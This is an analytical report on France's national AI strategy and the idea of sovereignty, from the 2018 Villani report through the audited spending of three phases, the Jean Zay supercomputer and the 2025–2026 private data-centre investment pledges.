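# France's national AI strategy and the idea of sovereignty, from the 2018 Villani report to 2026

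## The Villani report, the 2024 commission and the meaning of sovereignty

France's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) funds research, training, public computers and help for companies, in phases that began in 2018, 2021 and 2025. Ministers have defended much of this spending in the name of *souveraineté* (sovereignty), by which they mean that France or Europe should be able to make its own decisions about the AI it uses. People who share that goal disagree about whether it requires computers in France, European owners, European law, or only another supplier in case the current one withdraws.

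Most of the reasoning comes from two official reports. Édouard Philippe, then prime minister, assigned the first to Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had just entered parliament. The mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018, with a full-time team of seven. Villani's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out on 29 March 2018 at a summit at the Collège de France in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron announced the national strategy at the same event, as Cassard (2019) recounts in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*. Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022 and, in a speech that European Scientist quoted, said the aim was to build an AI ecosystem "in France and in Europe".

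### Villani's argument

Villani's argument starts from France's dependence on foreign technology. Because digital value chains are global, he argued, the countries that lead in AI will capture much of the value of the systems they transform and will also control those systems. He saw this already happening in France. The education ministry had signed an agreement with Microsoft, and the domestic intelligence service used software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. American platforms received almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France over one month. He concluded that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects.

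His footnote to that word refers to Catherine Morin-Desailly, a senator who wrote for the Senate's European affairs committee. After more than seventy hearings, she warned in *L'Union européenne, colonie du monde numérique* (Morin-Desailly, 2013) that Europe was becoming a colony of the digital world, because it was growing dependent on foreign powers and was at risk of underdevelopment. Six months later, in *La colonisation numérique de l'Europe* (Morin-Desailly, 2013), a speech to a cyberdefence symposium, she admitted that the earlier title was a little provocative but stood by it.

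Morin-Desailly applied the word "colony" to the European Union, not to France. She wrote that only the Union has the critical mass to have influence in cyberspace. She criticized the French government for thinking about the subject in purely French terms, since it had announced its own data protection law while Brussels was negotiating a European regulation that would apply directly. Villani shared her fear of becoming a colony but usually wrote "France and Europe", and he rarely considered what happens when the two disagree.

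His first remedy concerned data. Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer writes, so whoever holds the examples has the advantage. Villani conceded that the big platforms had won the contest over personal data. He expected the next contest to be over sector-specific data, such as driving records or medical images, and thought France and Europe could compete for it. He wanted the state to open its own data, push companies to pool theirs and in some cases force them to publish it, and take a firm position on data transfers outside the EU. He wrote that data policy had to be "structured around the goals of sovereignty and strategic autonomy".

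Villani noticed that data open to everyone would also be open to Google. An earlier official inquiry had warned that forced openness could mainly help the largest internet companies, and he responded by asking for case-by-case access.

He then wanted the state to concentrate its support on health, the environment, transport, and defence and security, four sectors that serve the public interest and needed government help. He left out banking and insurance, also French strengths, because private firms were already investing and did not want the government involved. Each sector would get a shared platform with data and computing power, temporary exemptions from some rules, and prize competitions modelled on those of DARPA, the American defence research agency.

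The state would also be a customer. Villani put public purchasing at about €71.5 billion a year and complained that procurement rules, with few exceptions, forbid buyers to prefer European suppliers, while the United States has its Buy American Act. He comes closest to defining what he fears when he writes that a country without its own industrial base has to use foreign technology "under conditions established elsewhere".

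Public research was losing people to private and often foreign companies, which recruited from state laboratories every week. Villani proposed creating a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes with less paperwork and better pay, at least doubling early-career salaries, tripling the number of people trained in AI within three years, and giving researchers a supercomputer. The state responded to the last proposal with a machine named Jean Zay.

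In the chapters on ethics, Villani called for certified experts to audit algorithms, developers to assess the risk of discrimination, and a standing ethics committee. Ethics was also relevant to sovereignty, because he regarded Europe's strict data protection as a strategic advantage. He supposed that if the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had existed twenty years earlier, Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably have found Europe harder to enter, and European rivals would have had time to grow. This is a guess that suits his argument, and the same rules would also have bound the European rivals.

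Whether Villani means French or European sovereignty depends on the subject. On chips he means Europe alone, and writes that "Europe today is neither sovereign nor autonomous" across the chain of component production. He doubted that Europe could catch up in advanced processors and preferred to bet on new energy-saving designs. For industrial policy he wanted to start with Germany, perhaps joined by Italy. In health, defence and energy, where national laws differ, France was to consolidate at home first and go to Europe later. The defence chapter of the French edition, Villani (2018), has a heading on the need for an "IA régalienne", meaning AI for the core powers of the state, which are national.

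Politicians never fully settled whether digital sovereignty should be national or European. The National Assembly report *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne* (Warsmann and Latombe, 2021) includes both in its title.

### The 2024 commission

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, reached the general public with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In September 2023 the government set up a commission to advise on it. The economist Philippe Aghion and the business executive Anne Bouverot chaired it. Its members sat in a personal capacity, but several had an obvious stake in the outcome, including Arthur Mensch, who heads the French model developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta.

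The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) appeared in March 2024 with 25 recommendations and a price of €27 billion over five years. The commission put that at roughly €5 billion a year, or 0.3% of public spending. The largest items were these:

| Purpose | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| European chips suited to AI | €7.7 billion |
| Digital and AI capacity in public services | €5.5 billion |
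| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | €3.6 billion |
| Health data and care | €3.0 billion |
| Use of AI across the economy, favouring European products | €2.6 billion |
| AI in higher education | €1.2 billion |
| Public research | €1.0 billion |
| Computing power | €1.0 billion |

The last line is surprisingly small, given that the same document calls computing power a prerequisite for strategic autonomy. The commission expected private companies to build most of the capacity, while the state guaranteed some of the demand and sped up permits and grid connections.

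Its chapter on sovereignty opens by defining a sovereign state as "one that is not subject to any other state". Taken literally, this would mean controlling every link in the chain, from chip factories to chatbots. The commission rejected that as technically and financially impossible, and as a poor fit for an open society. It chose "interdependence", a position between total dependence and self-sufficiency. In its view, France should become very good at a few links, so that others need it as much as it needs them. The commission calls this strategic autonomy and names five things to work on.

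Venture capital investors put $2.8 billion into AI in France in 2022 and $56.8 billion in the United States. After adjusting for the size of the two economies, the 2024 commission concluded that France should at least triple its investment. It proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, with €7 billion from companies and €3 billion from the state.

The commission based its computing target on the number of users it wanted to serve by 2026. Five companies would train foundation models (the large general models behind chatbots) and need 2,000 chips each, half to train the models and half to run them. Fifty companies would adapt such models, with 200 chips each, and a thousand would only use them, with ten each. Each group would therefore need 10,000 chips, for a total of 30,000 Nvidia H100 processors or their equivalent, drawing about 21 megawatts. This total also matched 3% of Nvidia's forecast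 output for 2024, in line with France's share of the world economy. It excluded the American tech giants, and the commission admitted that one or two centres for a single giant would double the figure. Investors pledged €109 billion within a year.

The other three headings are data, talent and deployment. The commission wanted to make France's digitised books, broadcasts and archives available to model developers while respecting authors' rights. It wanted to attract 10 to 15% of the 3,000 to 5,000 people in the world whom it judged able to make a difference to an AI industry. It also wanted French companies to adopt AI sooner, noting that only 30% of them used cloud computing, compared with 45% in Germany.

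### What changed in six years

Generative AI explains much of the difference between the two reports. Villani saw data as the raw material. He thought that jobs needing thousands of graphics processors at once were quite rare and confined to a limited field of research, and that most users could manage with dozens, rented from a shared cloud. By 2024 the commission was planning for several French companies with thousands of processors each. The data that mattered had also changed, because generative models need cultural material more than personal records. Existing models worked less well in French because developers had trained them mainly on English.

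Technology explains less of the change in attitude to American companies. Villani welcomed the research laboratories that Facebook and Google were opening in Paris, but feared that they would draw talent away from the public universities. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission credited American laboratories in Paris with hiring young French people who then founded start-ups, and wrote that measures to attract foreign groups can "contribute to the sovereignty of France and Europe". Villani wanted European firms to run the shared AI cloud, and heard from experts that only the French company OVH seemed strong enough. The commission kept its proposed tender open to suppliers from outside Europe, and proposed a tax credit for renting computing power if the computers were in France. It was also less patient than Villani with privacy rules. It argued that French rules went further than European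 law required, and that prior authorisations for access to health data should be abolished.

Villani and the 2024 commission would judge success differently. Villani, who did not ask for a "European-style Google", would probably look for European suppliers winning public contracts in his four sectors and for researchers staying in public laboratories. The commission would look for capacity: triple the investment, 30,000 chips, a place among the top five countries in AI research, and enough strength in a few parts of the AI value chain to bargain with. It could count a large data centre built outside Paris by an American company as progress, though Villani would have had doubts.

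### Four tests of sovereignty

Both could be right about that data centre, because sovereignty has several meanings. Four tests help to keep them apart. They are an analytical device for comparing cases, and neither official report sets them out:

- **Location.** Do the machines and the data sit in France, or at least in Europe?
- **Law.** Which governments and courts can give the operator orders?
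- **Ownership.** Who owns the operator and decides what it does?
- **Replacement.** If a foreign supplier withdrew, could users carry on with something else, and how soon?

An American-owned data centre on French soil meets a definition of sovereignty based on location, but not one based on ownership. It only partly meets one based on law, because French and European rules apply to the site but the parent company also answers to the US government. The commission had a recent example in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set out a duty for American cloud companies to notify the US government when foreign customers used them for certain large AI models. Because the duty fell on the company, a French start-up could hardly have escaped it by renting the company's machines in France. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and France had no say in either decision.

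How easily a customer can replace its provider depends more on the customer's own technical choices than on the data centre. A hospital that runs an openly available model on standard software can move to another host, but moving is much harder if it has built everything on one provider's own tools. Even a French-owned data centre would most likely still depend on processors from Nvidia, which in the commission's words has "a virtual monopoly" in designing certain key chips.

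Taiwan has made this trade-off openly. According to the commission, data centres and computing power for AI must be on Taiwanese soil for resilience, but their owners can come from anywhere. It reports that three American companies provide almost all of the capacity.

### Is the word too vague to guide spending?

A sceptic could object that if sovereignty covers chip design, old television archives, visas for engineers and a tax credit for renting American-owned computers in France, it can justify almost any spending. It can also justify opposite policies, since France can invoke it both to attract foreign companies and to shut them out. Even Morin-Desailly (2021), a supporter of digital sovereignty, called for a move from words to deeds in *Souveraineté numérique*, eight years after her colony report. The commission's own list of costs partly supports the sceptic, because it gives a sum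 and usually a ministry for each recommendation but not the dependence that the money would remove. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether €7.7 billion spent on chips would buy more independence than the same sum spent on computers.

The best reply is the commission's comparison with electricity. France does not need to generate all the electricity it uses, but "it would be dangerous to be forced to import 80% of our electricity". Few people find energy security too vague to pay for, because engineers can ask what would stop working if a supply failed, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI. The commission expects AI uses in tax, health and justice to become too sensitive for computers outside Europe, and planners can estimate the cost of keeping each one running without its present supplier. Sovereignty then means insuring a minimum level of service, and the four tests show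 which risk a given sum covers.

This approach works better for computing than for culture or talent, but even for computing it is incomplete, because the commission doesn't say what share of imports is safe. By its own figures, three American companies took 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021. The commission calls the same percentage dangerous for electricity, although the cloud figure is a share of growth, not of total spending. Without a threshold, or at least a list of services that must keep working after a cut-off, an auditor can check whether the state spent the money but not whether the spending made France more sovereign.

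## Public money and the Jean Zay supercomputer

France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, has twice tried to establish what the strategy cost. It reviewed the research programme in April 2023 and the rest of the strategy two years later, in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). It tracks public money through three stages: programmed (set aside in a plan), committed (legally promised to a recipient) and paid. Announcements use the programmed figure, which is usually the largest.

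### Phase one, 2018 to 2022

The €1.5 billion that Macron promised in 2018 became €1,527 million in the plan, of which the state committed €1,272 million.

| Phase one | Programmed (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Support for the economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 |
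| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research ended up with 46% of the money. Much of the effort went into four interdisciplinary institutes, the 3IA, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. These were the state's version of the network Villani had proposed. An international jury chose them in April 2019, but they only really started in 2021. They brought together 150 research chairs, and Inria, the national computer science institute, estimated that they funded almost 500 doctoral students and postdocs in four years. The state also paid for 43 chairs elsewhere and about 300 doctoral contracts.

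The Cour des comptes thinks this kept France from falling behind in research. It is more critical of the jury's selection, which gave more weight to the projects than to the universities behind them and left out Paris-Saclay, one of the strongest. Recruitment from abroad was also disappointing, which some of those involved blamed on low salaries.

Companies got less than a third of what the plan had set aside for them. The "AI Challenges" scheme paid for trials in the four sectors Villani had picked, but the sponsors later adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. The government cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital education after two years of preparation. The auditors say this delayed the development of sovereign AI components for schools and universities by several years.

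These totals are approximate. The state paid for phase one out of existing budgets and funds, many of which weren't only for AI, so officials had to decide afterwards how much of a general grant counted as AI spending. They had great difficulty reconstructing the figures for the auditors, and the published total changed with each political announcement. Nobody could produce a reliable figure for private contributions. In 2023 the Court asked for a single budget document on AI. The government now keeps one for the strategy, but still has none covering all public spending on AI.

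### Phase two, announced in 2021 and carried out from 2023

In November 2021 the government announced a second phase worth €2.1 billion, meant to spread AI through the economy. The state would contribute €1.5 billion through France 2030, the €54 billion investment plan that Macron had presented a month earlier. Most of the second phase started in 2023, and by then the budget had shrunk to €1.055 billion and the priorities had changed.

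ChatGPT caused much of the change. When officials designed the phase, they consulted scientists widely on its main research programme, and generative AI did not come up as a priority. A year later, France depended almost completely on foreign generative AI technology. The government made generative AI a fourth priority and trimmed other schemes. The budget for the largest of these, the IA Clusters that succeeded the 3IA institutes, fell from €450 million over seven years to €360 million over five.

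The position on 30 June 2025 was as follows:

| Phase two | Programmed (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Paid (€ million) | Paid, as share of programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 | 20% |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 109 | 50 | 37% |
| Embedded, low-energy and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 | 43% |
| Adoption by companies | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 75% |
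| Total | 1,055 | 830 | 289 | 27% |

The Cour des comptes gives a payment rate of 35%, which is a share of the €830 million committed, although the same sentence mentions the €1.1 billion programme. The state had paid 27% of the programme's total and about 19% of the €1.5 billion announced in 2021. Almost a third of the payments went to a European microelectronics project (€50 million) and a supercomputer extension (nearly €40 million).

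The IA Clusters had received €61 million of their €360 million by June 2025. The state first committed the money in November 2024, and 17% in eight months is a normal pace for a five-year programme. The delay came earlier, in the three years between announcement and commitment. Any France 2030 decision above €15 million needs approval from an executive committee and then the prime minister, which takes months. The main schemes also waited for political confirmation at annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair. The auditors accept that part of the delay came from careful assessment of the projects.

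The nine clusters, which include the four former 3IA institutes, are supposed to train more than 100,000 people a year by 2030, up from about 39,000 in 2023. Private partners had to add at least 20% to the public money, and most added far more. The partners include Airbus, Thales and EDF, but also Facebook's French subsidiary, Meta and the Chinese company Huawei. The Court would like publicly supported research to favour French companies, but admits that this is hard to reconcile with scientific excellence.

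In 2024 the government chose four indicators for the phase: the number of people trained, the world ranking of French research, the money raised by start-ups, and the share of companies using AI. None of them measures dependence on foreign suppliers. Money that a French start-up raises in California counts towards the start-up total, and a company that buys an American chatbot counts as a company using AI.

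Other official totals differ in what they include. The office that runs France 2030 counted €3.4 billion committed to AI by the end of 2024, including AI projects in the plan's other programmes. *L'entreprise 5.0*, by the senators Michallet and Garnier (2026), puts the cost of the French strategy at €2.4 billion. This matches the sum of the rounded totals for the first two phases, €1.3 billion committed and €1.1 billion programmed. Commitments alone for the two phases come to €2.1 billion. Even the €3.4 billion total is well below the roughly €5 billion a year that the 2024 commission asked for.

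### Phase three and the €655 million

The government opened phase three in February 2025, just before the international AI summit in Paris. In a foreword to the government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the prime minister wrote that the sudden success of DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, had restarted the race and that Europe needed a strategic awakening. The phase had four priorities: computing power and other critical links in the AI supply chain, talent, faster adoption, and trustworthy AI.

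In July 2025, France launched a separate plan for AI adoption by companies, "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"). The French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025) presented it as a way to put AI "at the service of all". The government wants every large French group, 80% of small and medium-sized companies and half of the very smallest companies to use AI by 2030. When the plan began, only 13% of small and medium-sized companies did. The plan provides 300 "ambassadors", an online academy meant to help train 15 million working people, state-backed loans, and consultancy visits for which the state pays 40% of the cost.

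The Cour des comptes lists the measures of phase three that had a price in 2025, and marks those that earlier plans already contained:

| Measure | € million | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Pionniers de l'IA", for high-risk projects in key industries | 100 | New |
| Support for French cloud providers | 100 | Already in the cloud strategy |
| Public and private computing capacity | 70 | Already in the cloud strategy |
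| Research chairs tied to permanent posts | 40 | Postponed from phase two |
| Chips and the software that connects applications | 25 | New |
| Total | 335 | |

So €125 million of the €335 million, or 37%, was new. The list leaves out some smaller schemes, such as a €30 million robotics research programme that the French government's *France 2030* (2025) announced in June 2025. It also leaves out a much larger promise of €10 billion in support for the sector by 2029 from Bpifrance, the public investment bank. The state made this promise but turned down the 2024 commission's idea of an AI fund of the same size. The sum is not comparable with a programme of grants, because Bpifrance can invest by buying shares, which it may later sell. Leaving Bpifrance aside, the auditors found the new phase far smaller than the first two, at a time when the stakes were higher.

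In June 2026, seven months after the audit, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a further €655 million through France 2030 for infrastructure, computing, research and companies, according to *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He said France could not accept new strategic dependencies in digital technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, counts a common assistant for about a million state employees as part of the sum, while Xinhua treats it as a separate announcement. The money runs to 2030, according to ABC Color's *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026). That is about €145 million a year, roughly half of what the state committed annually in phase two, but it comes on top of the measures above.

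It is hard to tell how much of the €655 million is new public spending. Boero (2026) found in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* that the 2027 budget bill, presented on 1 October 2026, has no article on AI and does not clearly show the sum. The government could still keep its promise by moving money within France 2030, which has a large budget. But a Sénat report on the previous year's budget had already criticised the government for repeatedly shifting funds between the plan's seventeen goals and levers without telling Parliament. In that budget, the government asked for only €450 million more for the entire plan. Most of the €655 million could therefore come from the plan's other goals, in which case AI funding would rise without a matching rise in public spending.

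The call for "Pionniers de l'IA" opened in September 2025, and the French government's *France 2030* (2026) named 28 more winners in June 2026. Naming winners does not itself commit funds, however, and the state has yet to publish accounts for phase three as detailed as those the Court assembled for phase two.

It is also unclear who was in charge. The national coordinator for AI had essentially one deputy, and the auditors wanted a proper secretariat under the prime minister by the end of 2025. Valentin, a right-wing member of parliament, wrote in a July 2026 parliamentary question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, that the coordinator had left a year earlier and the post had stayed empty for eight months, until March 2026. He attributes this observation to the Court, which cannot be right because its report came out in November 2025. He also asked for the results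 of the first two phases, goal by goal, including a forgotten target of 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025. The minister had not replied a week later.

### How Jean Zay works

Jean Zay, the supercomputer that Villani asked for, has been running since 2019 on the Paris-Saclay campus. The CNRS, France's largest public research organisation, operates it for Genci, the public body that provides national computing facilities. Research teams, companies and public administrations can apply for time. The great majority do open research and pay nothing, while the others pay a reduced price. A team of engineers at Jean Zay and in four regional centres helps users adapt their programs. The Cour des comptes says this combination of machine and support staff inspired the European Commission's "AI factories".

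Jean Zay started at 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion calculations a second. That was modest even then, since the American supercomputer Summit ran at 200 petaflop/s and Switzerland's Piz Daint at 25. Extensions in 2020 and 2022 raised Jean Zay to 37 petaflop/s, and a further extension under phase two raised it to 126, about the speed that the American supercomputer Sierra already had when Jean Zay opened.

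Jean Zay's last extension is the best-run item in the programme. The government announced it in June 2023, committed €40 million that December and had paid almost all of that by mid-2025. Genci added €5 million. It helped that an experienced operator was enlarging a machine it already had, so no jury had to choose between rival universities. The machine stayed in service during the work and now does almost three times as much computing per unit of electricity. Its waste heat warms the equivalent of 1,500 homes. However, the €10 million for support engineers was not committed until December 2024, and the delay caused staffing problems.

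Requests for time on Jean Zay now total more than five times what is available. Some of this demand is to be expected because the time is free, and nobody knows how many applicants would still come if they had to pay. But requests also exceeded supply after every earlier extension, and training large models takes far more computing than most research did in 2019. For comparison, the armed forces opened a classified supercomputer called Asgard in September 2025 at a cost of €600 million, twice the total paid out under phase two by that June.

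Jean Zay's best-known product is BLOOM, a large language model that an open international collaboration called BigScience trained on it in 2022. BLOOM performed about as well as GPT-3, the OpenAI model of the same generation. OpenAI went on to make ChatGPT, but nothing comparable came of BLOOM. According to the Cour des comptes, this was because nobody was responsible for following the project up, bringing companies together and finding enough money. This explanation is plausible but perhaps a little hard on BigScience, which set out to do open research, not to launch a product. OpenAI also needed a further round of training, with people rating the answers, to turn its models into a usable assistant. Free computing time covered BLOOM's initial training, but the French strategy had no instrument for this further round. At the start of 2023, France had only one company working on large language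 models.

Alice Recoque, the successor, will be an exascale machine, capable of more than a billion billion calculations a second. The state's cloud programme and EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, share the cost. Construction is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to the audit. The government aims to raise France's public computing capacity to 1.2 exaflop/s, six times the 2025 level.

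Jean Zay meets three of the four tests of sovereignty: it is in France, it is subject to French law, and public bodies own and run it. It does less well on the fourth, replacement, because its AI processors come from the American company Nvidia. The French manufacturer Eviden is building another supercomputer, Alice Recoque, with processors from AMD, which is also American. France will then have a second supplier but still depend on the United States. If the US government restricted exports, both machines would keep working, but the French state could not expand them.

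### Credits and criticisms

The Cour des comptes judges French AI research and start-ups fairly favourably. France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-most in the world. It has over 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. About ten French companies now work on generative AI, a field in which several rankings put France first in Europe. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries, between September 2024 and September 2025. The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, which runs France 2030, uses that fifth place as its indicator for AI in its *Rapport d'activité 2025*.

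It is unclear how much of this the strategy caused. The clusters received their first commitments two months after France was ranked thirteenth, so they can hardly explain its rise of eight places within a year. The main call for generative AI projects had paid out only €9 million by June 2025, far less than private investors put in. The state's contribution was probably more indirect. It had paid for doctorates and computing time since 2018, and the national coordinator met many founders before they had set up their companies or decided to do so in France. The auditors cite many people in the field who regard this network as one of the strategy's most valuable results. No one has tested the claim, because the government evaluated neither phase before starting the next.

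The main failure is adoption, which was the stated purpose of phase two. The only scheme to promote it, IA Booster, advised companies on where AI could help them. The government cut its budget from €25 million to €10 million in 2023. About 700 companies bought the first diagnosis and about 120 went on to plan a project. Michallet and Garnier count 159,000 small and medium-sized companies in France, so the scheme reached fewer than one in 200.

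The government justified this on the grounds that France 2030 supports suppliers more than customers. Officials expected a successful French start-up to spread AI further than visits to individual firms could. The coordinator's office also judged that IA Booster could not grow and did not really correct a market failure. Even so, "Osez l'IA" brought back the same kind of visit two years later.

Companies started using AI without much help. Senators Michallet and Garnier report that use among small firms almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, though 32% still had no plans to adopt it. Employees often bring in AI tools without the company's knowledge or any security checks. The senators add that French firms depend heavily on American digital tools, and that the fees they pay help to finance American investment. They want the chambers of commerce to take over advising small firms, and the state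 to buy more from French suppliers.

From 2023 the strategy contained no money for AI in public administration, which Villani had treated as essential. The Cour des comptes concludes that the administration has fallen behind. Seven years after the Villani report, about a third of its recommendations had still largely not been carried out.

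## The €109 billion of private investment pledges

When France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, President Macron announced that companies and funds would invest €109 billion in AI in the country. This is the best-known figure in French AI policy, and it consists of private pledges that are not binding until contracts, permits and financing follow.

A National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies later obtained a breakdown. About €95 billion was for data centres, the buildings full of processors in which companies train and run AI models. The inquiry's rapporteur, the Green deputy Chatelain (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, lists these investors:

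| Investor | Country | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | 50 |
| Data4 and Brookfield | France and Canada | 15 |
| Fluidstack | United Kingdom | 10 |
| Amazon Web Services | United States | 6 |
| Evroc | Sweden | 4 |
| Prologis | United States | 3.5 |
| Iliad | France | 2.5 |
| Digital Realty | United States | 2.3 |
| Equinix | United States | 0.6 |
| Sesterce | France | 0.4 |
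| Telehouse | Japan | 0.4 |
| Total | | 94.7 |

More than half of the €109 billion comes from MGX, an Emirati investment fund linked to the sovereign fund Mubadala. American companies account for €12.4 billion, and French companies, excluding Data4, for €2.9 billion, or 3% of the total.

The total was less firm than the table suggests. The Emirati pledge at the summit was €30 billion to €50 billion, and the €109 billion includes the upper figure. Fluidstack dropped its plan in March 2026. Without its pledge, and with the lower Emirati figure, the data centre pledges come to about €65 billion. The list also gives no dates, so readers can't use it to check whether the investors are on schedule.

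The pledges are about a hundred times the €1.055 billion that the state planned to spend on the second phase of its strategy, from 2023 to 2025, but the two sums pay for different things. Most of the public money was for grants to universities and companies, and grants don't have to earn a return. The private money would mostly buy buildings, electrical equipment and imported processors, and investors will spend it only if they expect customers. The nearest public equivalent to that spending is the €40 million extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer.

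### From pledge to data centre

A developer first needs land near a high-capacity power line. It then applies to RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid and connects any site above 40 megawatts. RTE makes a technical and financial offer. By signing it, the developer reserves capacity and starts paying for studies, which suggests a serious project but doesn't guarantee that it will be built. The developer and RTE then sign a connection agreement. By that point, the developer usually has its permits, the courts have dealt with any challenges, and RTE has received about 30% of the connection cost.

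According to Chatelain, connecting the large sites now in service took four to five years on average. Paperwork took two to three years, and RTE's construction work another eighteen months to two years. Her figures for mid-2026 show how few projects have got that far:

| Stage | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| In service, eight sites | 612 |
| Connection agreement signed, seven projects | 1,200 |
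| Capacity reserved | 14,922 |

Developers reserved 7,715 megawatts in 2025, five times as much as in 2024. The summit probably helped, although the worldwide boom would have brought some of these projects anyway. RTE assumes in its forecasts that between 30% and 60% of the projects will go ahead.

The developer also has to raise money, order processors and find customers. Mistral had done the first two by March 2026. It closed a loan of $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia processors for its own data centre, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026). The purchase is nearly half the number of processors that the 2024 commission wanted for the whole country, and Mistral isn't on the list of pledges.

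Others may find it harder to borrow. *La chute fait très mal* (Rochefort, 2026) reported in November that companies linked to data centres had lost $4.2 trillion in market value and that investors had been turning away from them since June. This favours the "hyperscalers", the large American cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can sign contracts worth tens of billions of euros that make a developer's project safe to finance.

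### What the state offers

Four days before the summit, the government set out its offer to investors in *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025). It had identified 35 sites totalling 1,200 hectares, some of them able to draw a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of power. The state-owned power company EDF (2025) provided six of the sites, and put the largest data centre then in France at 250 megawatts.

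A recent law had cut the target time for permits from nine months to six. The government also planned to exempt data centres from the national public debate procedure and to remove one level of court appeal, which it expected to save nine to eighteen months. A "fast track" is meant to connect sites above 400 megawatts to the grid in less than four years. Five sites had fast-track status by July 2026.

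Nuclear power also gives France a surplus of low-carbon electricity. The country exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, and generating a kilowatt-hour there emits 22 grams of carbon dioxide, against an EU average of 179. Large data centres that meet certain conditions can get a tax reduction of €10.50 per megawatt-hour and a rebate of €5.70 per megawatt-hour on grid charges. A one-gigawatt site running at full capacity all year would save about €140 million if it qualified for both. That is roughly half of what the state had paid out under phase two by June 2025, and the AI budget does not include it.

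Cheap power may matter less than ministers suggest. Mistral's Arthur Mensch told the inquiry that electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of producing an AI model's output. Investors probably value a quick grid connection more than a discount on electricity.

### The campus at Fouju

The largest pledge is for a site at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. France and the United Arab Emirates formed a partnership on AI in May 2024 and signed an agreement on 6 February 2025 for 700 megawatts of capacity. The plan has since grown to 1.4 gigawatts, more than twice the combined capacity of the eight large sites now in service. In June 2026 the backers announced an extension to 3 gigawatts. The first phase is due in 2028.

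MGX controls the development company, Campus IA, in which Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral hold minority stakes. Campus IA finds the land and arranges permits and grid connections, and will then sell plots to data centre developers. Khazna, another Emirati company, will probably operate the first phase. The developers will probably own the processors and choose the customers, so Bpifrance's stake is in a company that will probably control neither.

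Apart from Mistral's reserved share and a partnership with the École polytechnique, an engineering school, Chatelain found nothing binding to ensure that Europeans will use the campus. Bpifrance told her that it chose MGX as a partner partly for the fund's excellent access to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. Choosing a partner for this access makes sense for a bank that wants paying tenants, but it fits poorly with ministers' presentation of the project as a step towards sovereignty.

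Residents disagree about the campus. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, describes a mayor with an annual budget of €650,000 who expects millions in tax each year, and about a hundred people holding a protest picnic. The regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary". Its opinion covers 11 buildings drawing about 850 megawatts, with 613 backup generators and 680 cooling units. The cooling units would hold over 500 tonnes of a PFAS refrigerant, one of the "forever chemicals", and leak about 15 tonnes of it a year. The campus will also cover some very productive farmland.

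By mid-2026 archaeologists were digging on the site, as French law requires before large construction projects. Environmental groups have filed six legal challenges, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in Le Monde. Completing the first phase in 2028 will be difficult if the courts are slow to rule.

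The next two pledges on the list have done no better. In July 2026, Data4 was still in talks over its fast-track site at Escaudain, in northern France, and Fluidstack's €10 billion pledge no longer stands. The smaller pledges are harder to track because the inquiry published only grouped figures to protect commercial secrets.

### The 2026 pledges and double counting

Companies pledged new investments faster than they built the projects they had already promised. In June 2026, they pledged €93 billion for 71 projects at Choose France, the government's annual event for foreign investors. The Japanese group SoftBank pledged up to €75 billion of this for 5 gigawatts of data centres. The first phase would cost €45 billion and provide 3.1 gigawatts in the Hauts-de-France region by 2031. In *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, Stanciuc (2026) described France's pitch as built on "other people's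 billions".

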